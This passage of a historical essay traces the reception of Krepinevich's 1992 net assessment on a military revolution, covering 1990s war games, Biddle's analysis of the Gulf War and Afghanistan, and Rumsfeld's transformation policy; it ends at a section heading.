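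Krepinevich also proposed "test strikes", in which an attacker would hit a few targets of one type, compare the effects with a simulation and then decide whether to destroy the rest. This would save expensive missiles and avoid needless damage to a country that would later need rebuilding.

These methods could be dangerous between two peer competitors. Whoever struck first might blind the other side and win early, so each would have reason to attack before the other did. He thought their forces might eventually adopt a "hair-trigger" posture in which machines fired on little warning. As protection, he suggested an idea from nuclear strategy, that each side should make sure it could still strike back after being attacked first.

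The military's organisation would also have to change. During the Gulf War, commanders had received more information than they could use, much of it irrelevant. Tons of maps reached the region, but many never got to the units that needed them, and some officers worked from grids sketched on paper. The military had usually responded by enlarging the staffs that sorted information. Businesses had done better by removing layers of management and giving more people direct access to information. Krepinevich expected officers to resist a similar change, because senior headquarters would lose the power to decide what their subordinates knew.

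He was no more optimistic about innovation in general. He found that peacetime innovation had succeeded when senior officers supported it and protected the careers of talented juniors who took it up. Civilian leaders rarely stayed long enough to force it on a service. This time the services would also have to change together, since a network of sensors and weapons could cut across all of them. He suggested organising forces by function instead of by service. He found "little evidence" that the American defence establishment was preparing for large-scale innovation or even considering it.

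### Who might compete

Krepinevich sorted other countries by their ability to compete. Category I states had the money, people and technology to compete at once if they chose. He put Germany and Japan there, with France and Russia as possible members and the European Union as the only likely organisation. Germany and Japan had little reason to compete with the United States, their main ally, so their inclusion shows that he was ranking capacity rather than hostility.

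Category II states could acquire some of the technology but could not yet match the leaders, though they might begin to compete significantly in about ten years. This group included China, India, Israel and Britain, and perhaps Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. France and Russia appeared again, so he was evidently unsure where they belonged. Elsewhere he named China, France and Russia among the countries that might become full competitors within twenty years.

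Category III states would be unable to compete in technology for two decades, so they would look for ways to make American technology useless, as North Vietnam had done.

The United States could try to dominate every part of the new competition, dominate only the most important parts, or wait and react. He thought the second option was the most prudent. A lasting monopoly seemed impractical, partly because civilian industry would increasingly develop the relevant technologies first. But a rival that bought a particular weapon would still need skilled people, training and a suitable organisation to make it work with its other systems. He therefore expected the American lead in connecting systems to last longer than the lead in any single system.

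He also discussed ways to keep others out. The United States could offer security guarantees to friendly states that stayed out, or lend them satellites and give them other help in a war. It could also try to remain one generation ahead, as a company does to discourage competitors from entering its market.

Krepinevich came closest to telling the services what to give up when he wrote that the United States "may wish to consider" putting less emphasis on large armoured operations, large surface fleets stationed abroad, manned aircraft and nuclear forces. Instead, it might want to dominate space operations, missile defence and long-range strike. He added that less emphasis did not mean abandonment, but the list included much of what the Army, Navy and Air Force valued most.

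### The Streetfighter State

Krepinevich paid close attention to advanced rivals, but he thought the most formidable threat of the next 10 to 20 years would arguably come from a Third World country with older technology and a better strategy. This "Streetfighter State", as he called it, might have nuclear weapons, cruise and ballistic missiles, some laser-guided bombs and access to commercial satellites. Its leaders would accept far heavier losses than the Americans would.

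Such a state would avoid the direct attack that had ruined Iraq. It would use terrorism, subversion and insurgency, and keep each act too small or ambiguous to provoke an American response. It would also appeal to foreign opinion and drag out negotiations. If its leaders could not wait, they might seize territory quickly and then stall.

Against an American attack, it would be content if neither side could see much, rather than try to win the contest for information. A nuclear explosion high above the earth would create an electromagnetic pulse that damaged electronics, and the Americans depended on electronics far more. Its commanders would surround targets with hostages and place troops beside chemical plants or nuclear reactors. They might blow up a plant themselves and blame the United States. If American troops occupied the country anyway, they would face a guerrilla war supplied from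 remote areas or from across a border.

Krepinevich called this probably a worst case, because it required clever leaders, a devoted population and good coordination amid chaos. It also showed a limit to his main argument, since long-range precision weapons could destroy only what an attacker was willing to hit, and the Streetfighter's strategy was to make the attacker unwilling. He left a fuller study of unconventional war and possible responses to it outside the scope of his first effort.

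### Four questions for the Pentagon's leaders

The closing section listed four "strategic management issues", problems that only senior officials could deal with. The first was how to identify the right innovations. Krepinevich wanted a broader search over the next two to three years, covering war at sea, in space and in the other areas the panels had neglected.

To promote innovation, he wrote, officials would have to keep experiments and learning going for decades rather than expect to design a set of reforms and carry them out. The joint staffs would need a larger role because so many of the changes would involve more than one service.

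Buying weapons was a related problem, because the Pentagon's system began with a careful statement of what a weapon must do, and nobody could write one for a way of fighting that did not yet exist. He suggested occasionally buying weapons in moderate numbers so that units could experiment with them. Smaller budgets might make officials insist even harder on getting the requirements right, which he considered the wrong response to so much uncertainty, though he admitted he was not at all certain what the right one was.

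The question about allies was the most delicate. The United States could develop the new capabilities with them, which might win their trust; lend them the results, which would make them dependent; or keep an advantage over everyone, which might discourage competition. Krepinevich did not choose among these options.

He also told the Pentagon's leaders that the assessment did "not imply a need for major near term changes in defense policy". For the moment, he said, they should concentrate on shrinking the forces without demoralising them, and on a new strategy for regional threats. In the cover memorandum, Marshall wrote that the department should turn to innovation and experiments in two or three years, once budgets had settled.

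This combination may help explain why the study got generally favourable reviews. The reviews surprised Krepinevich because the study implied fundamental reform of the services. A general could agree that war would be very different in twenty years without giving up anything in 1992. Marshall was blunter in his May 1994 memorandum, where he said he would cut the forces further, and even reduce the readiness of some units, if that was the only way to free money for long-term goals.

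### What could prove it wrong

Krepinevich called his suggestions "very tentative", and much of the text is conditional. His central claim was that leading powers would exploit the new technologies "sooner or later", which sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. A critic in The National Interest complains that Marshall "consistently hedged his strategic bets", and cites as an example his admission in 1999, after almost twenty years of studying the subject, that analysts still had no framework or adequate models for the effects of information warfare. The 1992 study had described dominance in information as possibly the key to everything else.

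The theory was also hard to disprove, because it held that new technology makes a revolution only when armed forces reorganise to use it. If a country bought the weapons and fought no better, Krepinevich could answer that it had failed to adapt, as France had. A fairer test would compare two forces with similar equipment, only one of which had changed its concepts and organisation. If that force did no better than the other, the result would count against the theory.

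Some of the forecasts were much easier to prove wrong. Krepinevich wrote that the next state in Iraq's position would "almost certainly" be more formidable within ten years than Iraq had been in 1990, and that it would probably have mastered nuclear weapons. He expected Russia to lack the resources to compete for at least a decade. He named the weapons that would become less central and the countries that might catch up. His comparison with the interwar years implied that a battle as decisive as the fall of France would eventually make the change in warfare clear to everyone.

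## 1992–2001: What the armed services accepted and what they did not

In 1992 Krepinevich found little evidence that the American defence establishment was preparing for large-scale innovation, but it had just won a war with many of the weapons he was writing about. ONA saw only part of the change before the services did, though its admirers usually say that it saw the change first.

The services had the weapons well before the 1992 assessment. Admiral Bill Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s and a leading supporter of the idea of a revolution, said that the military had "engineered and acquired" the systems behind the Gulf War victory from the late 1970s to the late 1980s. *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004), which quotes Owens, puts the main period of innovation between 1973 and 1986. Many people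 thought these capabilities had appeared suddenly because they first saw them at work in 1991, just as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Tomes thinks this mistake distorted the policy debate that followed.

The services had also done more work on doctrine than Krepinevich's finding implied. The Navy's new doctrine command, which Marshall had only recently heard about, was meant to extend the ideas of AirLand Battle to the sea. The Air Force had issued a new basic doctrine manual in March 1992, four months before the assessment circulated. In *The Coming Military Revolution*, FitzSimonds (1995) cites that manual as part of his evidence that every service's doctrine now treated speed of operations as central.

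Most officers did not believe that all this amounted to a break with the past. FitzSimonds and van Tol complained in 1994 that officers had published little about such revolutions in their professional journals and that the service colleges had not made them a focus of study. They suggested several reasons. Budgets were falling, so officers did not want to discuss ideas that might threaten what they had. The services had also just won, and a winning military feels less need to change. And armed forces have usually innovated badly when they had no well-defined problem to solve. Both men worked for Marshall and were trying to recruit writers to the subject, so they had some interest in finding neglect, but any reader of the journals could have checked the complaint.

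In a 2010 article, Stephen Rosen, a political scientist who had also worked for Marshall, asked why Marshall saw a sharp break where many other American officials saw gradual improvement. He credits Marshall's earlier work on Soviet nuclear doctrine and his access to intelligence about Soviet military thinking. He thinks the Gulf War did little to form Marshall's ideas and may have discouraged more original thinking in the rest of the military. Owens remembered it similarly: "instead of a revolution we had a summer of Desert Storm victory parades". Rosen warns that he relied on published material and personal impressions, not ONA's internal documents. But Adamsky, in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, also finds that the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the Soviet argument, although its own technology was well ahead of Moscow's.

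ONA was behind the services on the weapons but ahead of most of them on the theory, so the claim that it saw the change first is fair only if "the change" means the theory.

### A change of name

By the spring of 1994, as FitzSimonds and van Tol noted, the term "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) was already replacing "military-technical revolution", which focused more narrowly on technology. Krepinevich later chose a third term, "military revolution", because it was closer to what scholars used and had no Soviet associations.

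The new name doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Cooper (1994), in *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, complained that analysts still spent too much time on revolutions as products of technology, and thought the original term might be partly to blame. In 1995, Air & Space Forces Magazine called "revolution" an awkward word for a trend that might take fifty years or more. By about 2000, officials were using "transformation" instead.

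### War games

Between 1993 and 1998 ONA sponsored a long series of war games and workshops on the RMA, most of them jointly with the services or other parts of the Pentagon. *The Strategic Meeting Engagement* (Blackwell 2000), a contractor's report for ONA, lists games held for all four services. The Army had a series called Dominating Maneuver, the Air Force imagined alternative air forces, the Navy worked on future operations, and the Marine Corps had its own RMA game. The services could take part in these games without committing to buy anything.

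Sponsoring games also gave each service some influence over what the revolution meant. Krepinevich had expected tanks to move into a supporting role, with long-range weapons doing more of the destruction. According to the Office of Net Assessment's *Dominating Maneuver Workshop VI Summary Report*, the Army's events were meant to explore the role of manoeuvre alongside precision strike, information warfare and space operations. With the Army as sponsor, participants were likely to conclude that manoeuvre still mattered.

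The scenario in Blackwell's report is set in 2025, when Iran has enough missiles and air defences to keep American forces out of the region. One Iranian armoured corps invades the Caucasus to reach the Caspian oilfields and another heads for the oil installations of Saudi Arabia, while a third waits to reinforce whichever does better. American troops have no safe base nearby, so they fly from the United States straight into battle. The Americans first launch long-range strikes and attack Iranian information systems. Aircraft then open a corridor through the defences and seize a landing area. In what Blackwell calls a "swarm", small ground units spread out, converge on one Iranian force at a time and destroy it.

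Much of this follows the 1992 assessment, including the opening strikes and the small, dispersed units, but ground troops deliver the decisive blow. Blackwell justifies this by arguing that some targets may be out of reach of precision weapons or too close to something the attacker can't risk hitting, and that there may be more targets than munitions. These points are reasonable, and they also give the Army a leading role in a form of war that might otherwise have reduced its importance.

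The 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published for supporters of the Air Force, drew a different conclusion from the same theory. It predicted that the advantage in combat would more often than not come from systems in air and space. It compared the 150 targets that coalition aircraft hit on the first day of the Gulf War with the about 50 sets of targets that the American Eighth Air Force struck in all of 1943.

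ONA's games continued after 1998. In *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*, Vickers and Martinage (2001) reported to the office on a set of games run by CSBA, the think tank that Krepinevich now directed. The opponent was an expansionist great power modelled on a rising China. The designers left the year of the war unspecified to avoid what a summary of the report calls "needless debate" about timing. This kept the players' attention on how to fight, but nine years after the first assessment the office was still leaving open the question of timing, which mattered most to anyone planning a budget.

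### Officers, a conference and the journals

Krepinevich was an Army lieutenant colonel when he wrote the assessment, and serving officers continued to do tours in the office. FitzSimonds had been an intelligence officer with the aircraft carrier *America*'s battle group during the Gulf War. He and van Tol published their 1994 article in Joint Force Quarterly, a journal for officers of all the services, and addressed it mainly to junior ones. They recounted, as a warning, that Dwight Eisenhower wrote an article about new ways to use tanks after the First World War. The chief of infantry told him his ideas were wrong and dangerous, and that he would face a court-martial if he published anything that contradicted infantry doctrine.

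In April 1994 the Army War College titled its annual strategy conference "The Revolution in Military Affairs: Defining an Army for the 21st Century". ONA helped to organise it, but not all the speakers were convinced of the idea. The historian Michael Howard gave the main address, which appears in Howard and Guilmartin (1994), *Two Historians in Technology and War*. Asked how much technology can change warfare, Howard answered, "Quite a lot". But he thought all war might still come down to close combat, and rich societies had grown unwilling to see their soldiers die in it. Vietnam and Somalia suggested to him that well-led armies with older weapons and a greater willingness to accept casualties could still win.

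Krepinevich took the argument to a wider public in September 1994 with "Cavalry to Computer", in The National Interest. In 1992 he had written that new methods of warfare would "probably" replace existing ones over several decades, but now he wrote that the world was "destined" to experience a revolution. Marshall was more careful, and still called the idea a hypothesis when he testified to the Senate in May 1995. Krepinevich also argued that revolutions in warfare are separate from wars. It took the Second World War to convince most of the world's armies, including much of Germany's own, that blitzkrieg worked. By this argument, an officer who saw no proof of a revolution in 1994 was in the same position as a sceptical German general in 1938, but he would also have seen no proof if the theory were false.

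The idea spread quickly after that. Tomes counts at least five Pentagon task forces studying RMAs by 1994. In 1996 the historian Dennis Showalter observed that "RMA" had replaced "TQM" (Total Quality Management) as the armed forces' "acronym of choice". But still only a few people were producing the ideas. The foreword to a 1995 study by Kievit and Metz refers to a "small band" of RMA analysts in the Pentagon, universities, think tanks and consulting firms, who had spent much of their effort defining and describing revolutions.

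### The official documents

Within a few years the Pentagon's leaders were using the language. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, issued *Joint Vision 2010*, a statement of how American forces should fight in the following decade. In the 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review, a study of strategy and forces under Defense Secretary William Cohen, officials acknowledged that a revolution in military affairs was emerging. Krepinevich served on the National Defense Panel, an outside group that Congress had asked to examine the same questions. The panel recommended a path towards very different forces and some directions for experiments. A chapter on the future of warfare from Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the Pentagon "an official convert".

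It is unclear how much ONA contributed to this apparent success. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, a Missouri State University thesis based partly on interviews with former senior officials, ranks Cohen's tenure among the periods when the office had least influence. It had far more under Donald Rumsfeld, who made "transformation" his programme after 2001. By 1997 the idea may have been spreading without ONA's help. Officials may also have found it easy to adopt because its language committed them to little.

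### What changed apart from the words

Krepinevich had asked the Pentagon to change what it bought, whom it promoted and how it organised its forces, so these are better measures of acceptance than the number of documents containing the phrase "revolution in military affairs" (RMA). On the whole, purchasing, promotion and organisation changed little before 2001. Tomes concludes that talk of an RMA outpaced changes in organisations and operational concepts, and that the debate did not significantly change the services' core capabilities.

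The reason was the budget. Defence spending was falling while the forces were busier than before. According to Tomes, few senior leaders would name an outdated programme, because doing so invited cuts and angered members of Congress whose districts would lose the money. The 1992 assessment had named several such programmes. Some research money did follow the new ideas. FitzSimonds notes that the Pentagon's science and technology strategy of September 1994 and War Breaker, a DARPA programme, both made nearly perfect, real-time knowledge of the enemy a formal goal. But American forces had struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, so the Pentagon might well have paid for such work without any theory of a military revolution.

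The assessment had already described the Pentagon as clinging to sunset systems in its procurement, and Owens thought the Pentagon was still not interested in embracing the RMA's full promise. The delay mattered because weapons last a long time. FitzSimonds and van Tol pointed out in 1994 that engineers designed the B-52 bomber in the late 1940s and that carriers served for more than forty years. Many of the main weapons of 2025, they wrote, would probably be designed and built in the next few years. A service could therefore accept the theory in its journals and still buy weapons that committed it to the old kind of force for another generation.

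The Navy's doctrine command was a real change in organisation, but the Navy had created it without ONA's knowledge. The Army set up a project called Army After Next, whose 1997 report describes a year of war games about the world of 2025. It was a serious study project backed by the chief of staff, but it was not a new kind of fighting unit.

The clearest evidence on units comes from ONA itself. In July 1992 Marshall suggested that the Pentagon turn to innovation and experiments in two or three years. Eight years later Blackwell described the purpose of his project as "to begin to suggest ideas" for experiments. He divided a revolution into four overlapping stages: new technology, new concepts, experiments with them, and the reshaping of forces. He wrote that the United States should now try to move beyond the first two. He proposed giving platoons substitute vehicles and sensors so that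 they could practise swarming in Washington State, and suggested that a permanent joint command might have to run such experiments. Some experimental programmes existed by then, since Blackwell was offering his ideas to the people running them. But he thought a transformation on this scale would take a decade or more and require the Pentagon to change its approach considerably.

There is less evidence about careers, although Krepinevich had considered it crucial to protect and promote innovative younger officers. In 1995 FitzSimonds was still asking whether the military could adapt to new specialties and basic skills, and perhaps to different professional values. He gave the example that officers might have to give up the detailed picture of the battlefield they were used to if machines analysed information and made decisions faster than people could.

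### The dissenters

Some of the best criticism came from people who accepted that a revolution was possible. Cooper, a defence consultant, circulated the first version of his paper privately in September 1992, two months after the assessment, and presented a revised version at the 1994 conference. He thought the information revolution might change war more deeply than most earlier revolutions had, but he complained that nobody had said what the United States wanted from it.

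Cooper also doubted that the consensus was as solid as it seemed. Analysts agreed that there was an RMA, but disagreed about what it consisted of and whether it was about to start, under way, or nearly over. He compared them to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. He argued that the Pentagon therefore had no detailed plan to follow and risked spending scarce money on a search for a "silver bullet" technology. He also thought it was too focused on beating another Iraq more efficiently, when its future enemies might be quite different. He asked whether an RMA would be any use in peacekeeping or against drug traffickers.

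Cooper also asked why a country that was so far ahead should want to start a revolution. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete and let its rivals start again on nearly equal terms. In the 1990s the United States had the equivalent of that older fleet. This is a better argument for caution than attachment to old equipment, although Cooper admitted that a rival might start the revolution whatever Washington did.

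FitzSimonds raised other doubts in 1995, while still at ONA. The theory depended on destroying the targets that an enemy's whole system relied on, but estimates of how many such targets a single country had varied by orders of magnitude, and only a war could test them. Success might also be dangerous, because an enemy who could not match American conventional forces would have more reason to get nuclear weapons. A retired Indian army chief had already concluded that nobody should fight the Americans without them. If victory became quick and easy, Americans might also struggle to decide which wars to stay out of. FitzSimonds still wanted the military to innovate, but he thought it was pursuing speed more because it could than because it needed to.

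The services' reluctance was sometimes more than inertia. *Anticipating Contemporary War*, a later essay from the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, calls it fortunate that stubborn officers and civilian scholars "blunted" the RMA, because its principles did not fit recent experience or the longer history of war. The political scientist Stephen Biddle objected that the RMA had become a candidate for government policy before scholars could examine its premises.

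### How much ONA caused

The strategist Colin Gray credits Marshall and ONA with introducing the concept to the American public debate by 1993 at the latest. ONA had commissioned the first assessment, lent officers to write about it, helped with the Army's conference and paid for many of the games. It therefore helped create the agreement of the mid-1990s, so the spread of its hypothesis is only weak evidence that the hypothesis was true.

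The assessment's influence on the forces is much harder to show, and even sympathetic writers claim little. Krepinevich wrote in 2002 that the assessments had affected the strategic debate and led to "calls for a transformation" of the military, which is a weaker claim than saying they had led to a transformation. Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* of *The Last Warrior* quotes Krepinevich and Watts as writing that Marshall's persistence in asking questions has "arguably" influenced American defence strategy, and the reviewer was disappointed to get no more than that from two former members of Marshall's staff. The Missouri State thesis finds that parts of the office's work sometimes "paralleled" important changes in policy. Such parallels would be expected whether ONA had caused the changes or the Gulf War, cheaper computers and smaller budgets had pushed everyone in the same direction.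 Distinguishing these explanations would require a decision about money, promotion or organisation that officials made because of the assessment and would not otherwise have made. The published record of the 1990s contains many speeches and war games, but no clear case of such a decision.

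## From the Gulf War to 2011: What combat showed, and the dispute over whether there was a revolution

American forces used more than 230,000 munitions in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, of which about 8 per cent were guided. In the 2003 invasion they used fewer than 28,000, of which about 65 per cent were guided. Barry Watts, Marshall's former assistant, wrote a review for ONA at CSBA in 2010. At a workshop for that review, some participants treated the growing use of guided weapons as their best evidence that the American military was well into the revolution.

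The percentages are misleading on their own. Eight per cent of 230,000 is about 18,400, and 65 per cent of 28,000 is 18,200, so the Americans used about 18,000 guided weapons in each campaign. The guided share rose because the number of unguided munitions fell from about 212,000 to under 10,000. That was still a big change. In 2003 American forces overthrew the Iraqi government with about an eighth of the munitions they had used to drive its army out of Kuwait, although that army was much weaker by then.

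The guided weapons had also improved. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, compiled the figures from the Gulf War Air Power Survey and, for 2003, the Air Force's own count. He notes that laser-guided bombs needed clear air. By 1999 the Air Force had the Joint Direct Attack Munition, which steers to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation and works through cloud. It cost less than $33,000 with its warhead and fuze, while a Tomahawk cruise missile cost almost $2 million.

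In 1993 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, estimated that killing a target took 12 to 20 times as many unguided munitions as guided ones. If both kinds had been used against similar targets in 1991, the 8 per cent of munitions that were guided would have destroyed at least as many targets as the other 92 per cent. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the tenfold gain that Ogarkov and Krepinevich had talked about. But it covers only the number of munitions needed to kill a target. An accurate bomb is no use against a missile launcher that nobody can find, and destroying a target may do little to win the war. The estimate also doesn't cover a war against an enemy with its own guided weapons.

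Watts himself was unsure about the word "revolution". He traced guided weapons back to 1943 and saw the British radar system of 1940 as the origin of the networks that direct them. He conceded that a change already sixty years old "could just as readily be characterized as evolutionary", and left the choice to the reader.

The services adopted guided weapons at very different times. American submariners turned to guided torpedoes in the 1940s because an unguided one was unlikely to hit a submerged submarine, which could also change depth. Tank crews still relied on guns in 2007 because a shell reaches an enemy tank before the tank can move out of the way. The Air Force had effective laser-guided bombs by 1972 but did not fully embrace them until the Gulf War. Watts thinks this was partly because fighter pilots prized their skill at dive-bombing. Combat had therefore persuaded the Air Force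 more than a year before Krepinevich's assessment circulated.

### Biddle's explanation of 1991

In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) thought that most people had drawn the wrong lesson from the Gulf War. He asked why only 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops had died, when Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high. Every published forecast had overestimated coalition losses, the best by a factor of three and most by more than ten. Biddle argued that this surprise had persuaded people that a revolution was under way, so it mattered why losses had been so low.

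The air campaign, which many people credited, could not explain the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and by Biddle's lowest estimate the crews of 600 of them fought back. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better American tanks could not explain the result either. The Marines attacked mainly in tanks from the 1960s without thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled team playing a Soviet-equipped enemy almost always beat American units with the newest tanks.

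Biddle looked most closely at the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, a troop under Captain H.R. McMaster, with nine tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles, came upon a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. In about 40 minutes the troop hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave no protection and marked the tanks' positions on the flat desert. Iraqi lookouts sent no warning. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many of the tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

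The Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had simulated the battle on computers. Biddle used the simulation to see how the American force of 68 armoured vehicles would have fared under other conditions.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis properly dug in and warned | Almost 50 |
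| Iraqis properly dug in but not warned | 5 |
| Iraqis warned but badly dug in | About 2 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes; Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis warned but badly dug in; Americans lack thermal sights | 39 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes; Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes; Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

Correcting one mistake barely helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still destroy them by exploiting the other. When the Iraqis corrected both, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite having the same superior equipment. Biddle concluded that modern technology mainly magnifies the consequences of mistakes. It drives a "wedge" between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little in a war between two skilled ones.

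The simulation improved the Iraqis more than it appears to. Biddle later explained that the model gave all troops American-level skill except where he introduced a mistake. The loss of almost 50 vehicles is therefore an estimate of what soldiers as good as the Americans might have done with Iraqi equipment. The real Iraqi army could not have matched it just by digging better positions.

Biddle and Krepinevich agreed that equipment alone does not win wars, but disagreed about what else an army needs. Krepinevich expected the advantage to go to forces that developed new concepts and organisations around sensors and long-range weapons. Biddle emphasised old skills, such as digging in, posting lookouts and coordinating artillery with tanks. He therefore opposed taking money from training to buy new weapons faster, and saw little benefit in hurrying to replace what Krepinevich called "sunset"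 systems.

Some of this criticism does not apply to the 1992 assessment. Krepinevich had compared the Gulf War to Cambrai, an early sign of a change still to come, so his forecast could be right even if 1991 was no revolution. Biddle's argument weakens the consensus that Marshall reported in his cover memorandum more, because the experts on ONA's panels reached that consensus soon after watching a victory that, on Biddle's account, almost everyone had misread.

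### The replies

Four analysts answered Biddle in the journal *International Security*. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) set out their arguments and tried to rebut each one.

Daryl Press thought either American skill or American technology would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment had defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Press argued that Iraqi shells at Wadi al Batin could not penetrate the M1 tank's armour even at close range. Biddle answered that defending armies have often suffered few losses, whereas the coalition had mostly attacked prepared positions. The Iraqis hit M1s no more than 11 times at Wadi al Batin but still destroyed four tanks with shots into the thinner side or rear armour. Better gunners might have destroyed many more.

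Thomas Mahnken and Watts instead attributed the victory to "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening, and to friction, Clausewitz's term for the confusion and accidents that upset plans in war. In their view, air power had blinded the Iraqi divisions and pinned them down before the ground war began, and the units that survived did not affect the outcome. They also accused Biddle of building his theory on one short battle.

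Biddle pointed out that the supposedly blinded Iraqis had moved about five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war started. Bombing also could not have caused all their incompetence, because they had fought just as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. His account of the ground fighting in 1991 is the more convincing one.

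Biddle's critics had a stronger argument about the future. They called the revolution a hypothesis and said that nothing in his account of 1991 could rule one out. Biddle had already conceded this in his original article, but he objected to a theory so vague that no evidence could count against it, and he thought that people who predict radical change should have to demonstrate it. That rule is reasonable for scholars, but defence planners can't always wait for a demonstration, because their weapons last for decades. They still need to know what evidence would show that they were wrong.

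In *Doctrine, Technology, and War*, Watts (1996) saw limits to how much the conduct of war could change, even if a revolution was under way. But he never accepted Biddle's conclusion. In 2005 Biddle wrote that none of the available definitions identified a single revolutionary period in conventional warfare since 1918. Watts replied in his 2010 review that by limiting the claim to conventional warfare, Biddle avoided explaining nuclear weapons. This is a weak answer, since the revolution in dispute was also in conventional warfare.

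### Afghanistan

In late 2001, American special forces helped local allies overthrow the Taliban by directing precision bombs onto Taliban positions. Many people saw this "Afghan model" as the future of war. *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002), which drew on 45 interviews with participants and an inspection of the battlefields, found the campaign "surprisingly orthodox". It concluded that heavy firepower had decided a ground war between the Taliban and America's allies.

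The early Taliban positions were easy targets. Biddle's *Foreign Affairs* article, *Afghanistan and Future Warfare*, describes troops on exposed ridgelines with little camouflage and haphazard trenches without overhead cover. Al Qaeda's fighters were more capable. Biddle also found that most defections came after the battle had turned against the Taliban, so they do not explain its defeat.

Biddle agreed that precision bombing had been crucial, but said that neither bombing nor ground attack could have succeeded without the other. In *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare* (2005), he extended the study to Iraq and found that the model worked only where the allies were about as skilled and motivated as the enemy. Malkasian observes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* (2021) that substantial local forces had also fought on the ground during the earlier air campaigns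 in Bosnia and Kosovo, but Americans still concluded that they could achieve their goals largely from the air.

Not all the Afghan evidence favours Biddle. The 1992 assessment had treated staying hidden as the key to survival, and in Afghanistan a position's survival did depend a great deal on whether the Americans could see it. But Krepinevich had expected long-range fire to largely decide battles before ground troops advanced in strength, whereas ground forces were essential to the result in Afghanistan.

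### Transformation

Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, made "transformation" official policy. Pentagon officials adopted what they called capabilities-based planning, which meant preparing for the kinds of weapons a future enemy might have rather than for a particular enemy. The idea of transformation also spread abroad, and in 2003 NATO created a command to transform its members' forces.

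Rumsfeld cancelled the Crusader, the Army's planned next self-propelled howitzer, after a dispute in which Watts was involved. The theory of a revolution is more likely to have helped stop this purchase than any in the 1990s, but Watts's account does not link the decision to the 1992 assessment.

Some supporters of transformation expected far more from sensors than Krepinevich had. In the mid-1990s Admiral Owens proposed that by about 2015 American commanders could have nearly perfect information about everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles square, large enough to include North Korea. He later added that they would also understand what the information meant. In 2010 Watts judged that the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan had given ample reason to doubt this.

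The Army planned to buy vehicles based on a similar idea through its Future Combat Systems programme. The vehicles would carry much less armour so that aircraft could deliver them quickly. For protection, they would rely on being hard to detect and on active defences against incoming fire. They resembled the "sunrise" systems of the 1992 assessment. In April 2009 Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, recommended cancelling the vehicles, partly because he doubted that better information could replace heavy armour in the close fighting of Iraq and Afghanistan. This counts against Krepinevich's forecast about tanks, at least for wars in cities and mountains, although he had warned the Pentagon not to scrap its heavy weapons soon.

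An early warning had come from a war game in 2002. Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side. Using forces that Iran might have by 2007, he launched a surprise attack at the start of the exercise and sank sixteen American ships in the Persian Gulf. He later complained to *Army Times* that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted". Krepinevich had warned about this kind of rigging in 1992.

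Van Riper's attack showed that planners could not assume they would see an attack coming, even from a much weaker enemy, although a game can't show that real missiles would have hit those ships. The result was less of a problem for the 1992 assessment, because Krepinevich had already listed large warships among the weapons that would become easier to find and hit.

### The insurgencies

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, insurgents drew American troops into close combat in cities, where long-range weapons were much less useful. Watts wrote in 2007 that it was hard to see how precision strikes from a distance could track down the leaders of terrorist networks or reduce anger at the United States in the Muslim world. He cited several critics, including McMaster, who had led the attack at 73 Easting. In November 2003 McMaster had published *Crack in the Foundation*, an essay about the assumption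 of "dominant knowledge" underlying defence transformation.

By 2008 and 2009, according to Watts, very few people in the American national security establishment were thinking much about military revolutions. Gates talked instead about "balance" between the wars the country was fighting and those it might fight later. *Hammes and Biddle on Future Warfare* (2009) welcomed this as a return to planning against particular threats after the unaffordable results of Rumsfeld's approach.

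The insurgencies do not obviously discredit the 1992 assessment. Krepinevich had described a "Streetfighter State" that would answer American technology with terrorism and guerrilla war, so officials who expected sensors to make the battlefield transparent were ignoring a good part of what he had written.

But Krepinevich had left the response to that threat for a later study, while suggesting that the Pentagon give more weight to space, missile defence and long-range strike. The war games that ONA later sponsored typically had a large state as the enemy. Krepinevich had called the Streetfighter State a probable worst case because it required so much. After their state collapsed, Iraqi insurgents still caused much of the trouble he had described, so he had overestimated what an enemy would need. The insurgencies count more against those who applied his ideas, including ONA, than against what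 he wrote.

### The 2010 review

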